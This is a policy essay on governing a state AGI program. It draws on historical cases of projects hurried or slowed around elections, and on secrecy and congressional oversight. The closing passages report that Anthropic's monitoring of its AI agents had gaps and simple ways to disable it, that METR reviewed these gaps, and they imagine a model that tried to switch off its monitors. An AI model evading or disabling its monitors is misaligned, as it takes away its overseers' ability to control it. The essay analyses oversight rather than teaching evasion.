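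Before each major step, the technical teams would give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The work would stop unless a supermajority of the board accepted it. Any technical employee could briefly halt a training run, but extending the halt would require increasingly senior approval. The president could order a halt alone. The board would judge only technical safety, and others would decide how to use AGI against rivals or negotiate with them.

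The board's main effect would be to stop the project at each checkpoint until enough members voted to continue. Under an ordinary appropriation, a program continues until someone assembles the votes to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A project that followed the rule strictly could therefore lose more time than the one or two years it might gain from pooling chips and money.

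Her models for choosing the members are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which watches over nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates the five members of each and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. If the AGI board copied this and required a two-thirds vote to approve a step, approval would take four votes. The president's party could not approve a step alone, and any two members could block one.

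The advice of Oppenheimer's panel in 1949 was not binding. If it had been, Truman could not have started the crash program without a change in the law. McMahon's committee would very probably have tried to change it, and a majority in Congress might have agreed. A board can protect a cautious decision from an impatient president more easily than from an impatient Congress, because Congress can repeal the act that created the board.

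Presidents can also pressure the board's members. In June 2025, three months before Hastings-Woodhouse published her proposal, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before his term ended. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump remove members of two other independent boards while their cases continued. If members expected to lose their jobs for refusing a training run, the board would be much less independent than the law intended.

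The Senate could slow the program by confirming no one to the board that approves training runs. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the new Senate might consider almost none of Trump's nominees over the next two years. If the board had too few members to vote, it could not approve the next training run, and the program would stop without anyone having judged whether it was safe. A president would foresee this and refuse to sign the act unless Congress made the board a condition of funding. Congress could insist on that if the president needed hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would have much less leverage if the program had started small, with money already in the budget and chips that companies had already bought.

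## State technology projects timed around elections

Congress can press a project to go faster, but presidents and ministers usually set its deadlines. If elections make them hurry, past government projects should show it.

A deadline shortly before a vote is weak evidence by itself that a project was timed around the vote. Americans hold a federal general election every two years, so a date picked at random has a one in eight chance of falling in the three months before one. The evidence is stronger if a leader mentions the election when discussing the schedule, or drops tests to finish in time. A leader may also want a project finished sooner and find that nobody can speed it up.

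### The missile gap

In the 1960 presidential campaign, candidates competed over who would build weapons faster. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had boasted after Sputnik that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". Senators Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in nuclear missiles, as Burkee (2004) recalls in *The Last Time Intelligence Was at the Center of a Presidential Election*. The senators accused President Eisenhower of spending too little on defense.

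The missile gap did not exist. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, people were comparing planned US missiles with "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of future Soviet ones. *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a talking paper the CIA drafted in 1968, concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy knew there was no missile gap. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says that CIA briefers told Kennedy so during the campaign, and that Eisenhower told him again the day before Kennedy took office. When reporters asked in February 1961, Kennedy said it was too early to judge, which Reeves calls a lie. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, says that the head of the CIA briefed Kennedy on July 23, 1960, and covered Soviet missiles. But Reeves also says that the agency's estimates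 were wrong and that the Soviets probably had only three intercontinental missiles. If the CIA still thought there were more, its briefing may not have settled the matter for Kennedy.

Kennedy won the presidential election on November 8, 1960, by about 0.2 percentage points. In March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for factories that could make twice as many Minuteman missiles. That September, an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minutemen, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly said Congress would not have accepted fewer.

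As a challenger, Kennedy had no program to speed up before the vote and no tests to cut. His campaign affected the pace after the election by committing him to a buildup that continued after the reason for it had gone. Eisenhower, who could not run again, resisted the pressure. The Navy's first Polaris missile submarine began its first patrol on November 15, a week after the election and too late to help Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, who ran against Kennedy.

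A challenger in 2028 could make a similar charge about China and AGI. The charge would be easy to make, and the winner might then feel bound to act on it.

### Apollo's deadline

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put Yuri Gagarin into orbit six weeks earlier, and a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba had failed days later. Kennedy chose the Moon mainly to beat the Soviets. In a memo on April 20, he had asked Vice President Johnson whether there was any space program with dramatic results that the United States could win.

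Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing, the end of the 1960s, was not much use to him in an election. He would have faced voters again on November 3, 1964, and a second term would have ended in January 1969. NASA privately aimed for 1967, which was not a presidential election year. In November 1962, the official in charge of its crewed flights wanted about $400 million more to bring the landing forward by some months. NASA's administrator, James Webb, opposed this, and Kennedy did not provide the money.

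In September 1963, in a conversation he taped at the White House, Kennedy complained to Webb that he would have to defend the Moon program in the campaign after more than a year with nothing to show. He asked whether the landing would come during a second term, and Webb said it would not. Kennedy wanted the kind of visible win that the theory of hurried launches describes, but the engineers could not give him one. Two days after the conversation, and two months before he was killed, he proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, which might have saved money but would hardly have been faster.

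NASA shortened its testing for reasons unrelated to any vote. In late 1963 its new head of crewed flight, George Mueller, decided that the Saturn V rocket would fly with all three stages working on its first launch, instead of testing one stage at a time. The approach worked. But in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and investigators found many faults in the spacecraft's design and workmanship. Pressure to keep to the schedule was probably one of the causes. No American crew flew again until October 1968. Nixon was president by the time astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, and he telephoned to congratulate them.

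Apollo was also less popular than most people remember. Launius (2003) collected surveys from the 1960s in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* and found only one time when a majority thought the program was worth its cost: 53% did at the time of the landing. Throughout the decade, 45–60% thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it. Over the next three and a half years, the share who wanted cuts grew to 40%.

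Polls from the period need careful reading because, as The New Atlantis points out, pollsters asked about space irregularly and changed their wording. Most of the surveys it found showed more opposition than support, though sometimes by a narrow margin. In a 1967 Harris poll cited by HuffPost, 46% opposed landing a man on the Moon and 43% supported it.

Launius concludes that the government carried out Apollo for Cold War reasons and that the public went along with it. In a later study, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (2017), he argues that a small group of enthusiasts advanced NASA's work and a larger group sustained it by accepting things as they were. Apollo lasted eight years without a lasting majority behind its cost, which is good evidence for the view that voters would hardly matter to a state AGI program. Public doubts may have counted for more once the project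 was near its goal. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, and in 1970 the agency canceled the last planned landings to save money.

### Missile defense in 2000

Two presidents made opposite decisions within 28 months about a system meant to protect the country from a small missile attack. It would launch rockets to smash into incoming warheads in space.

In July 1999 President Clinton signed a law that made it national policy to deploy a national missile defense "as soon as is technologically possible". He planned to decide the following year whether to start building, so that the system could be ready in 2005. An interceptor hit its target in the first test, in October 1999, but interceptors missed in January and July 2000. On September 1, 2000, 67 days before the presidential election, Clinton announced that he was not confident enough in the technology to go ahead and would leave the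 decision to his successor.

Clinton could not run again, but his vice president, Al Gore, was the Democratic candidate. Approving the system would have tied Gore to a weapon that had just failed twice, and canceling it would have let Republicans call him weak on defense. Postponing the decision avoided both problems. But there is no good evidence that this was Clinton's reason, and the test failures are enough to explain the decision. The Pentagon's chief of operational testing, Philip Coyle, also thought the testing had not gone far enough. Russia objected to the plan, and several allies were uneasy about it.

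A government does not always want to launch something before a vote. In 2000, delay was the politically safer decision because the public had seen the failures and few Americans feared an imminent attack.

### Missile defense in 2002–04

The politics of missile defense changed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made Americans far more afraid of foreign enemies. In June 2002 the United States left the treaty that prohibited a nationwide missile defense. On December 16, President George W. Bush signed a directive to start deploying a system in 2004, and he announced it the next day. Boese's *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* gives the target as September 2004.

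The White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-23* (2002) attributes the decision to the threat from hostile states such as North Korea, which might use missiles to stop the United States from helping its allies. It cites Clinton's 1999 law and does not mention an election, but an official directive would be unlikely to do so. It also calls the results of recent tests "impressive". An interceptor had missed its target five days before Bush signed the directive, but five of the eight attempts since 1999 had succeeded, a better record than the one available to Clinton.

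The Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon in charge, aimed to have the system working by September 30, 2004, 33 days before the presidential election. September 30 was also the last day of the government's financial year, when many federal programs have deadlines.

Auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, thought the timetable left too little room for testing. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), published that April, found that intercept tests had fallen at least ten months behind, while the deadline for putting the system into service had not moved. None of the parts had flown in the form about to be installed, so GAO expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when it went on alert.

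To keep the date, the agency accepted less equipment at a higher cost. It had hoped to have up to ten interceptors in place by September but now expected five. Its cost estimate for the first two-year stage rose by $1.12 billion to $7.36 billion, even though that stage now included less equipment.

GAO recommended that independent testers try the system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon refused, saying the law did not require this for a system still in development. Thomas Christie, Coyle's successor as the Pentagon's head of testing, had warned in a report that production delays were putting "tremendous pressure on the test schedule", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. The agency was acting on most of the flight-test recommendations the testing office had made under Coyle, but another GAO report found that it would not finish many of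 the changes before September.

The Missile Defense Agency was still confident that the system would protect the country from a limited attack. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the agency had done the work needed to field a first capability by the end of September 2004, as planned. The government declared that it had this capability at the end of the year, with eight interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*. In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch.

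Bush did little to present the deployment of missile defense to voters as a triumph. The Washington Times (2004) reported in December that the Pentagon had put the system in place quietly, without a ribbon-cutting. Bush did campaign on the subject, telling Boeing workers in Pennsylvania in August that opponents of missile defense did not understand the threats of the century. His *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002) had also presented the deployment as part of a commitment he made on taking office, and he probably wanted to be able to say that he had kept it.

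The deadline clearly left less time for testing, but the main evidence that Bush chose it because of the election is the date itself. This case is the most like a state AGI program because a government agency was developing a secret military system for its own use, and its leaders could decide how much testing was enough.

### The vaccine and the two-month rule

President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the election of November 3, 2020, and publicly told supporters that one might arrive "before a special date". His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, asked Stephen Hahn, head of the Food and Drug Administration, to shorten the timetable as much as possible. These details come from an August 2022 report by the Democratic majority on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which relied on Hahn's testimony and officials' messages. Hahn also said that Trump wanted quick approval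 to save lives, and Trump may have had both motives.

The government had already found one way to speed up the vaccine without weakening the testing. In July 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech if the vaccine won approval, so the companies could start manufacturing before they knew whether it worked. A failed trial would have wasted money and time, but nobody would have received a bad vaccine.

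The White House objected to an FDA rule about side effects. That summer the FDA had told manufacturers to follow at least half the people in their large trials for at least two months after the last dose. In Mezher's *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (2020), Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, explained that rare reactions such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination. He also said that, with trials this large, the rule would very probably give the FDA data on at least 3,000 people who had passed the two-month mark.

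In September the FDA sent the rule to the White House as formal guidance. Officials there saw that it would probably delay any authorization until after the election, and they held it back. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

The FDA then found another way to publish the two-month standard, by including it in an appendix to papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask for permission. After the FDA released them on October 6, Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved too. Trump complained on Twitter about "another political hit job".

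The guidance was not legally binding, as Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) noted. It still worked because the FDA could refuse to authorize a vaccine and the companies did not want to defy the agency. Nine companies had pledged in September to wait for proper evidence of safety and effectiveness before applying. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, told a symposium that manufacturers would follow the guidance because they needed the public to see the agency's approval. They had reason to worry, since a Pew survey in September found that only 51% of Americans would take a vaccine if it were available, down from 72% in May. A vaccine that looked rushed would have been worth less to the companies, and possibly to Trump.

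### Whether the rule kept the vaccine from arriving in time

The two-month rule seems to have done less to keep a vaccine from arriving before the election than its supporters and critics often claim. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for authorization on November 20, and the FDA granted it 21 days later, on December 11. At that speed, the companies would have had to apply by October 13 to get a vaccine authorized by the election on November 3. But on October 27 Pfizer's chief executive said that the trial had not yet confirmed 32 infections, the number needed for the first planned look at the results.

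The rule probably delayed the companies' application by about 11 days, since they announced their first results on November 9 and could otherwise have applied almost at once. Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by then, so the delay was not trivial, although few doses were available at first.

Good news about the trial could have come before the election even if the vaccine itself could not be ready by then. In a trial like this, neither the companies nor the volunteers know who received the vaccine. Once enough people have fallen ill, an outside committee compares those who received it with those who did not. Science magazine reported that November that Pfizer and BioNTech had first planned for the committee to do this after 32 infections. The FDA urged them to wait for more, because a result based on fewer infections is more likely to be due to chance, and they agreed on 62.

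While the FDA considered the change, the companies stored swabs from volunteers with suspected infections without testing them. Under the old plan, they would have had to report the results if they had confirmed a 32nd case. The FDA approved the change on November 3, election day. When the companies tested the stored swabs along with new ones, they had 94 cases, and the committee met on November 8. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the next day that the vaccine worked. By November 18 the trial had 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, Fortune (2020) reported. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine was 95% effective (1 − 8/162).

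Trump accused the FDA and the Democrats of denying him "a Vaccine WIN". *Science* found no evidence that politics had affected the decision, and both companies denied it. The question resurfaced after the drugmaker GSK passed a tip to federal prosecutors in late 2024, according to Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data until after 2020*. The following June, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist. He called the accusation a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025).

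Storing the swabs may well have delayed the announcement from just before the election to just after it, whatever the companies intended. Scientific rules can affect the timing of results in ways that favor one candidate, and a losing candidate will naturally suspect the people who applied them. But the FDA had a sound reason to want more than 32 cases, and had given it before anyone knew the results.

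### A treatment with no such rule

The FDA yielded further that August over convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid. Trump reportedly wanted it authorized by Friday, August 21, because the Republican convention began the following Monday. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too thin, and their objections delayed the decision. The FDA authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the convention, and Trump announced it at a hurried press conference.

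Hahn misstated the FDA's analysis there when he said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. The analysis had found a death rate 35% lower among some patients who received plasma rich in antibodies than among similar patients whose plasma had fewer. If 10 of 100 patients would have died on the weaker plasma, a 35% reduction would save three or four of them. Hahn apologized the next day.

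The president, the agency and most of the officials were the same for the plasma and vaccine decisions, so they can't explain why the FDA kept its vaccine standard. Plasma was a fairly safe treatment for people who were already ill, while a vaccine would go to hundreds of millions of healthy people, and this alone might have made the FDA stricter. But the FDA had also told vaccine makers in advance exactly what evidence it wanted. For plasma, researchers had not managed to run the randomized trials that would have settled whether it worked, and officials had no published threshold to cite when the White House called.

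Pressure on the FDA continued after the election. On December 11 Meadows reportedly told Hahn to authorize the vaccine by the end of the day or resign. The outside advisers had already met in public, and Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency would go ahead, so the White House could gain a few hours at most.

### Merkel's moratorium

German Chancellor Angela Merkel moved to curtail nuclear power just before a state election in 2011. In late 2010 her government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima power plant. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months. On March 15 she and the leaders of the states concerned agreed to shut down the seven oldest reactors while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. Baden-Württemberg, a state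 that Merkel's party had governed since 1953, was due to vote on March 27.

The best evidence that Merkel had an electoral motive comes from her economy minister, Rainer Brüderle. On the day of her announcement, he told a private meeting of industry leaders that the coming state elections had put politicians under pressure and that their decisions were not always rational. The minutes leaked to a newspaper three days before the vote. Brüderle said they misreported him.

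If the moratorium was meant to win the state election, it failed. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24% and led a German state government for the first time. Voters may have doubted that a change of position so soon after the extension was sincere, and they had an alternative in the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their founding.

Merkel did not reverse course after losing the state election. The expert review found in May that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima's had been, but in June parliament voted by a large majority to close them all by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, after an extension during the energy crisis. The election therefore can't fully explain the decision to close the reactors, but it might explain why Merkel acted within three days of the Fukushima accident instead of waiting for the review.

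Officials rushed to close two reactors at Biblis as a precaution and skipped some steps. Courts later ruled the order unlawful, partly because the authorities had not properly heard the company that ran the reactors. A government could pause its own AGI program more easily, since there would be no private owner to sue.

### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Next vote | Evidence of an electoral motive | Testing | Outcome |
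|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's "missile gap" campaign, 1960 | November 8, 1960 | Strong | None at stake before the vote | Faster buildup from March 1961 |
| Apollo, May 25, 1961 | November 3, 1964 | Weak in 1961, stronger by 1963 | Fewer rocket tests, but not for a vote | Fatal fire in 1967, landing in 1969 |
| Clinton defers missile defense, September 1, 2000 | November 7, 2000 | Weak | More tests before any deployment | Decision passed to Bush |
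| Bush orders missile defense, December 16, 2002 | November 2, 2004 | Mostly the date | Tests slipped, deadline did not | Eight interceptors by the end of 2004, next two tests failed |
| Plasma, August 23, 2020 | November 3, 2020 | Strong | No randomized trial | Authorized a day before the convention |
| Vaccine standard, October 6, 2020 | November 3, 2020 | Strong | Two months of follow-up kept | Authorized on December 11 |
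| Merkel's moratorium, March 14, 2011 | March 27, 2011 | Fairly strong | Safety review added | State lost, all reactors later closed |

Leaders facing elections tended to act against whatever voters feared most at the time, which sometimes meant slowing or stopping a project. In 1960, when Americans feared Soviet missiles, the presidential candidates promised to build missiles faster. Merkel shut down reactors in 2011 because German voters feared a meltdown. In the fall of 2020, many Americans feared both the virus and a rushed vaccine, which helps explain why the White House gave way on the two-month rule.

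The pattern of governments speeding up or slowing down technology projects in response to voters' fears is easier to find afterwards than it would be to predict. Voters always fear several things, so someone who knows the outcome can pick the fear that fits it. The events that frightened voters might also have led a government to act with no election coming. Gagarin's flight, for example, led to Apollo more than three years before Kennedy would have faced voters again. Still, the pattern gives a reason to doubt that elections would push an AGI program in only one direction, since the same president might speed it up after a Chinese breakthrough and halt it after an accident.

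Independent testers limited haste when they could withhold approval. GAO and Christie criticized missile defense publicly and in detail, but neither could block the deployment of interceptors. The FDA could refuse to authorize a vaccine, and its standard for authorization was public. Coyle had no more formal power in 2000 than Christie had in 2004, but Clinton reached the same view as Coyle after two recent test failures, while Bush had already committed to a date.

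People could also refuse the vaccine, but the government didn't need their consent to defend them with an untested interceptor. The managers of a state AGI program would have to care whether people trusted a product they released to the public. They would have much less reason to care about trust in a model used only inside the laboratory, for weapons design or for research on its successor.

### How often leaders hurry

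These cases don't show how often governments rush projects before elections. People remember them because a decision came close to a vote or because someone accused a leader of playing politics, so they will seem to confirm that elections matter. The many projects with deadlines far from an election get little attention. Some dates near elections are also coincidences, and the Genesis Mission's 270-day deadline, about ten weeks before the 2026 midterms, may be one of them.

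A fair test would start with a list of all large government technology projects, compiled without regard to their launch dates. If launches were unrelated to elections, about 12 in every 100 would fall in the three months before a federal general election. In a list of 100 projects, 20 or more would fall in that period by chance only about once in 40 times. A researcher who found 20 or more would then need to check whether those projects had also been tested less. Brender and Drazen came closer to this standard in their study of deficits, because they did not select elections that looked suspicious. They found that elections had almost no effect on deficits in established democracies.

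Even a complete list of state technology projects timed around elections would leave out the cases where leaders wanted to hurry a project and could not. In 1963, Kennedy worried about having nothing to show voters. Historians know this because he secretly recorded his meetings, and the public first heard that tape in 2011.

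## What secrecy does to accountability

Apollo was a public program, so voters could follow it even though they did not hear Kennedy's private worries about it. A state AGI program might be secret, which would weaken voters' influence on its pace. Leaders would have less reason to slow down after a failed safety test if it were classified, because voters could not punish them for ignoring it. They would also have less reason to hurry if they could not campaign on a classified breakthrough.

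Under complete secrecy, both effects of elections would mostly disappear. Officials would set the pace according to what they feared from China and what their engineers could do, much as in the scenarios with small committees. But few leaders would want complete secrecy, because they would have to hide good news as well as bad.

### Revealing the success and hiding the risk

American presidents control most classification and can usually declassify information when they like. A president could announce that the program's model had designed a new antibiotic while keeping secret a report that the same model had tried to switch off its monitors.

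In the earlier example of a launch before an election, the chance of success added 1.2 points of vote share on average, and hurrying broke even when 60% of any serious harm became public before the vote. Suppose officials can hide half of that harm by classifying it.

| What voters can learn | Average effect of hurrying, in points |
|---|---|
| Success and harm | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| Neither, except harm that officials fail to hide | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
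| Success, and harm that officials fail to hide | 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6 |

Complete secrecy removes this leader's electoral reason to hurry. Selective disclosure gives the leader a stronger reason to hurry than full openness would, so a partly secret program could be more rushed than either a fully secret or an open one.

Voters cannot easily infer bad results from a weapons laboratory's silence, because the laboratory has a legitimate reason to stay silent whether its tests went well or badly. Buyers can make that inference about sellers who are able to prove the quality of their goods. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that such sellers have to reveal even mediocre results, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

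During the 1980 campaign, the Carter administration disclosed a secret military program's success but not its failures. President Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Republicans called him weak on defense. On August 22, 1980, about ten weeks before the election, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Pentagon kept the program's failures classified, including the crashes of both prototypes in 1978 and 1979. Ronald Reagan accused the administration of giving away a secret to win votes. Brown replied that press leaks that month had already made the program's existence impossible to hide, which was largely true. Carter lost the election by almost ten points.

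Selective disclosure may be harder with AGI, because the same fact can be evidence of both success and danger. A president who boasted that the program's models were doing most of the research on their successors would also be announcing what many safety researchers fear most.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and Congress never openly debated it. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime weapons research, asked that the president's next estimates to Congress include at least $315 million (Bush, 1942, in *Present Status and Future Program*). Congressional leaders helped hide the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

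In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee on waste in war contracts, began asking about a huge land purchase near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. On June 17, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him by telephone that it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed at once to leave it alone. A month later he wrote to a friend who was a former senator that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. He got his first full briefing in April 1945, after becoming president.

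In February 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall told the House speaker, majority leader and minority leader what the money was for. Four senators learned of it that June, bringing the total to seven of the 531 members of Congress. They agreed to the secret funding because they wanted the United States to get the bomb before Nazi Germany did, according to Shortform's *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*, a summary of reporting by Catie Edmondson.

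By early 1945 other members of Congress were losing patience. The under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, described the problem to Stimson in a memo that February (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The project employed 120,000 people, and members had heard rumors of waste from their constituents. Patterson had just asked a House subcommittee, in a closed session, to let him move more money to the project. He told its members that the army had spent $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions, but they did not object.

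Representative Albert Engel of Michigan was less accommodating. He said he had a duty to ask what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he found out more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting a few members of "outstanding discretion" visit the two main sites. Five House members, including Engel, toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that May.

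The army could hide the project's purpose but not its size, so Engel asked about waste. He did not know about the bomb, so he could not ask whether building it was wise. Members of Congress who suspected a secret AGI program would probably also start by asking about the electricity bill and the cost of the buildings, and the program's managers could answer those questions fully without mentioning a safety test.

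### Whether the fear of an inquiry hurried the bomb

On March 3, 1945, James Byrnes warned President Roosevelt that spending on the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion with no assurance yet that it would succeed. Byrnes ran the office that coordinated the war economy and had spent ten years in the Senate, according to a profile by the Nuclear Museum. He thought Congress would cooperate while the war lasted, but a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" afterwards.

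He advised having outside scientists review the project, and perhaps continuing it on a smaller scale. The prospect of scrutiny therefore gave him a reason to consider slowing down, while others saw it as a reason to deliver results. Jack Madigan, an aide who went with Patterson to the meeting with Engel, reportedly joked that if the bomb worked, Congress would investigate nothing, and if it failed, Congress would investigate nothing else. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that when he urged restraint that May, Byrnes asked how anyone would get Congress to pay for atomic research without showing results for the money already spent.

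Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory never worked harder to speed up its work than after Germany, the original rival, surrendered. This fits the idea that officials wanted something to show for the money, but the United States was also still fighting Japan, and thousands of people were dying every week.

Historians disagree about how much the money mattered. Stanley Goldberg, in *Racing to the Finish* (1995), argued that the project's leaders hurried partly to justify what they had spent. J. Samuel Walker, in *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997), lists the cost among Truman's reasons for using the bomb but ranks it far below ending the war quickly. Barton Bernstein has argued that officials had assumed for years that they would use the bomb once they had it, so they hardly needed another motive. By the time Byrnes wrote his memo, the pace depended mainly on how fast the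 plants could produce uranium and plutonium.

The fear of an inquiry probably added a little pressure to the Manhattan Project, which was already going as fast as it could. It could add more to an AGI program that could still speed up by cutting its testing. But officials will fear an inquiry only if they expect the secrecy to end, as Byrnes expected it to end with the war. Officials in a program justified by a long rivalry with China might not expect that.

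### Classified briefings now

Each chamber of Congress set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s, after investigators found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The law requires the intelligence agencies to keep these committees informed. For the most sensitive covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.

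The rule on eight leaders covers only covert action, so it would apply if the government secretly used an AGI against another country, but not while it was building one. A secret Pentagon program would more likely be a "special access program", which restricts information to a named list of people. The Pentagon has to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting one. For especially sensitive programs, the secretary of defense can withhold the usual reports and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Those few members would know more than Truman did in 1943, but they could do little on their own.

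In July 2003, the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a program to wiretap people without warrants. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without being able to consult staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove later that he had objected. A member of Congress who had to judge a safety test on an AGI would need expert help even more than Rockefeller did.

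Members of the full committees have more influence because they have cleared staff and can attach secret conditions to the budget, but they still cannot take their case to voters. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not tell them what the interpretation was, so voters had to decide whether to trust his warning. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can still punish them, and an agency may stop sharing secrets with them.

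### Colaresi's case for delayed disclosure

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that a democracy can keep secrets and still hold its leaders accountable, as long as the secrets come out later. Voters know that some secrecy protects them but that leaders can also use it to hide incompetence or abuse. Because voters cannot tell which is happening, they may refuse to support policies that would help them, a problem Colaresi calls the secrecy dilemma.

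Colaresi's solution is strong oversight after the fact, through freedom of information laws, a free press and legislatures that can demand documents. Leaders who expect exposure have a reason to behave while the secret lasts. Voters who know this have a reason to trust them, which makes it easier to raise money for defense. Colaresi concluded that democracies with stronger oversight did better in foreign policy than those with weaker oversight, so oversight need not put a country at a disadvantage against a rival.

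The argument depends on two conditions that an AGI program might not meet. Exposure has to come while the people responsible still have something to lose, and the country has to be able to recover from whatever they did. If a secret has a 10% chance of coming out each year, it has a 65% chance of coming out within ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which a cautious official would take seriously, but only a 19% chance within a two-year program. American rules generally call for automatic declassification after 25 years, by which time most of those responsible would have retired or died.

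If a program released a system that nobody could control, no later inquiry could undo the release. Delayed disclosure would then help only by deterring leaders from releasing it, and it deters them least when they are confident that nothing will go wrong. It would work better for offenses a country could recover from, such as hiding an accident or misleading Congress about a test. Congress could also shorten the delay, perhaps by requiring the program to publish its main safety findings 90 days after each deployment instead of after 25 years. Even 90 days could be too long if one system was soon building the next.

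### What outsiders learned about Anthropic

AI companies already keep some of their most important results from the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who judged the state of AI by the products on sale would have slightly underestimated it.

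The report also had a private version. Anthropic publicly admitted that its monitoring did not cover all of its AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It omitted the specific weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search engines and training data, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The precaution is sensible, since a model could learn from such a list how to avoid its monitors.

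METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against people's wishes was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even though nothing in the report was false.

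Anthropic withheld more the following month, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. In August the company had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

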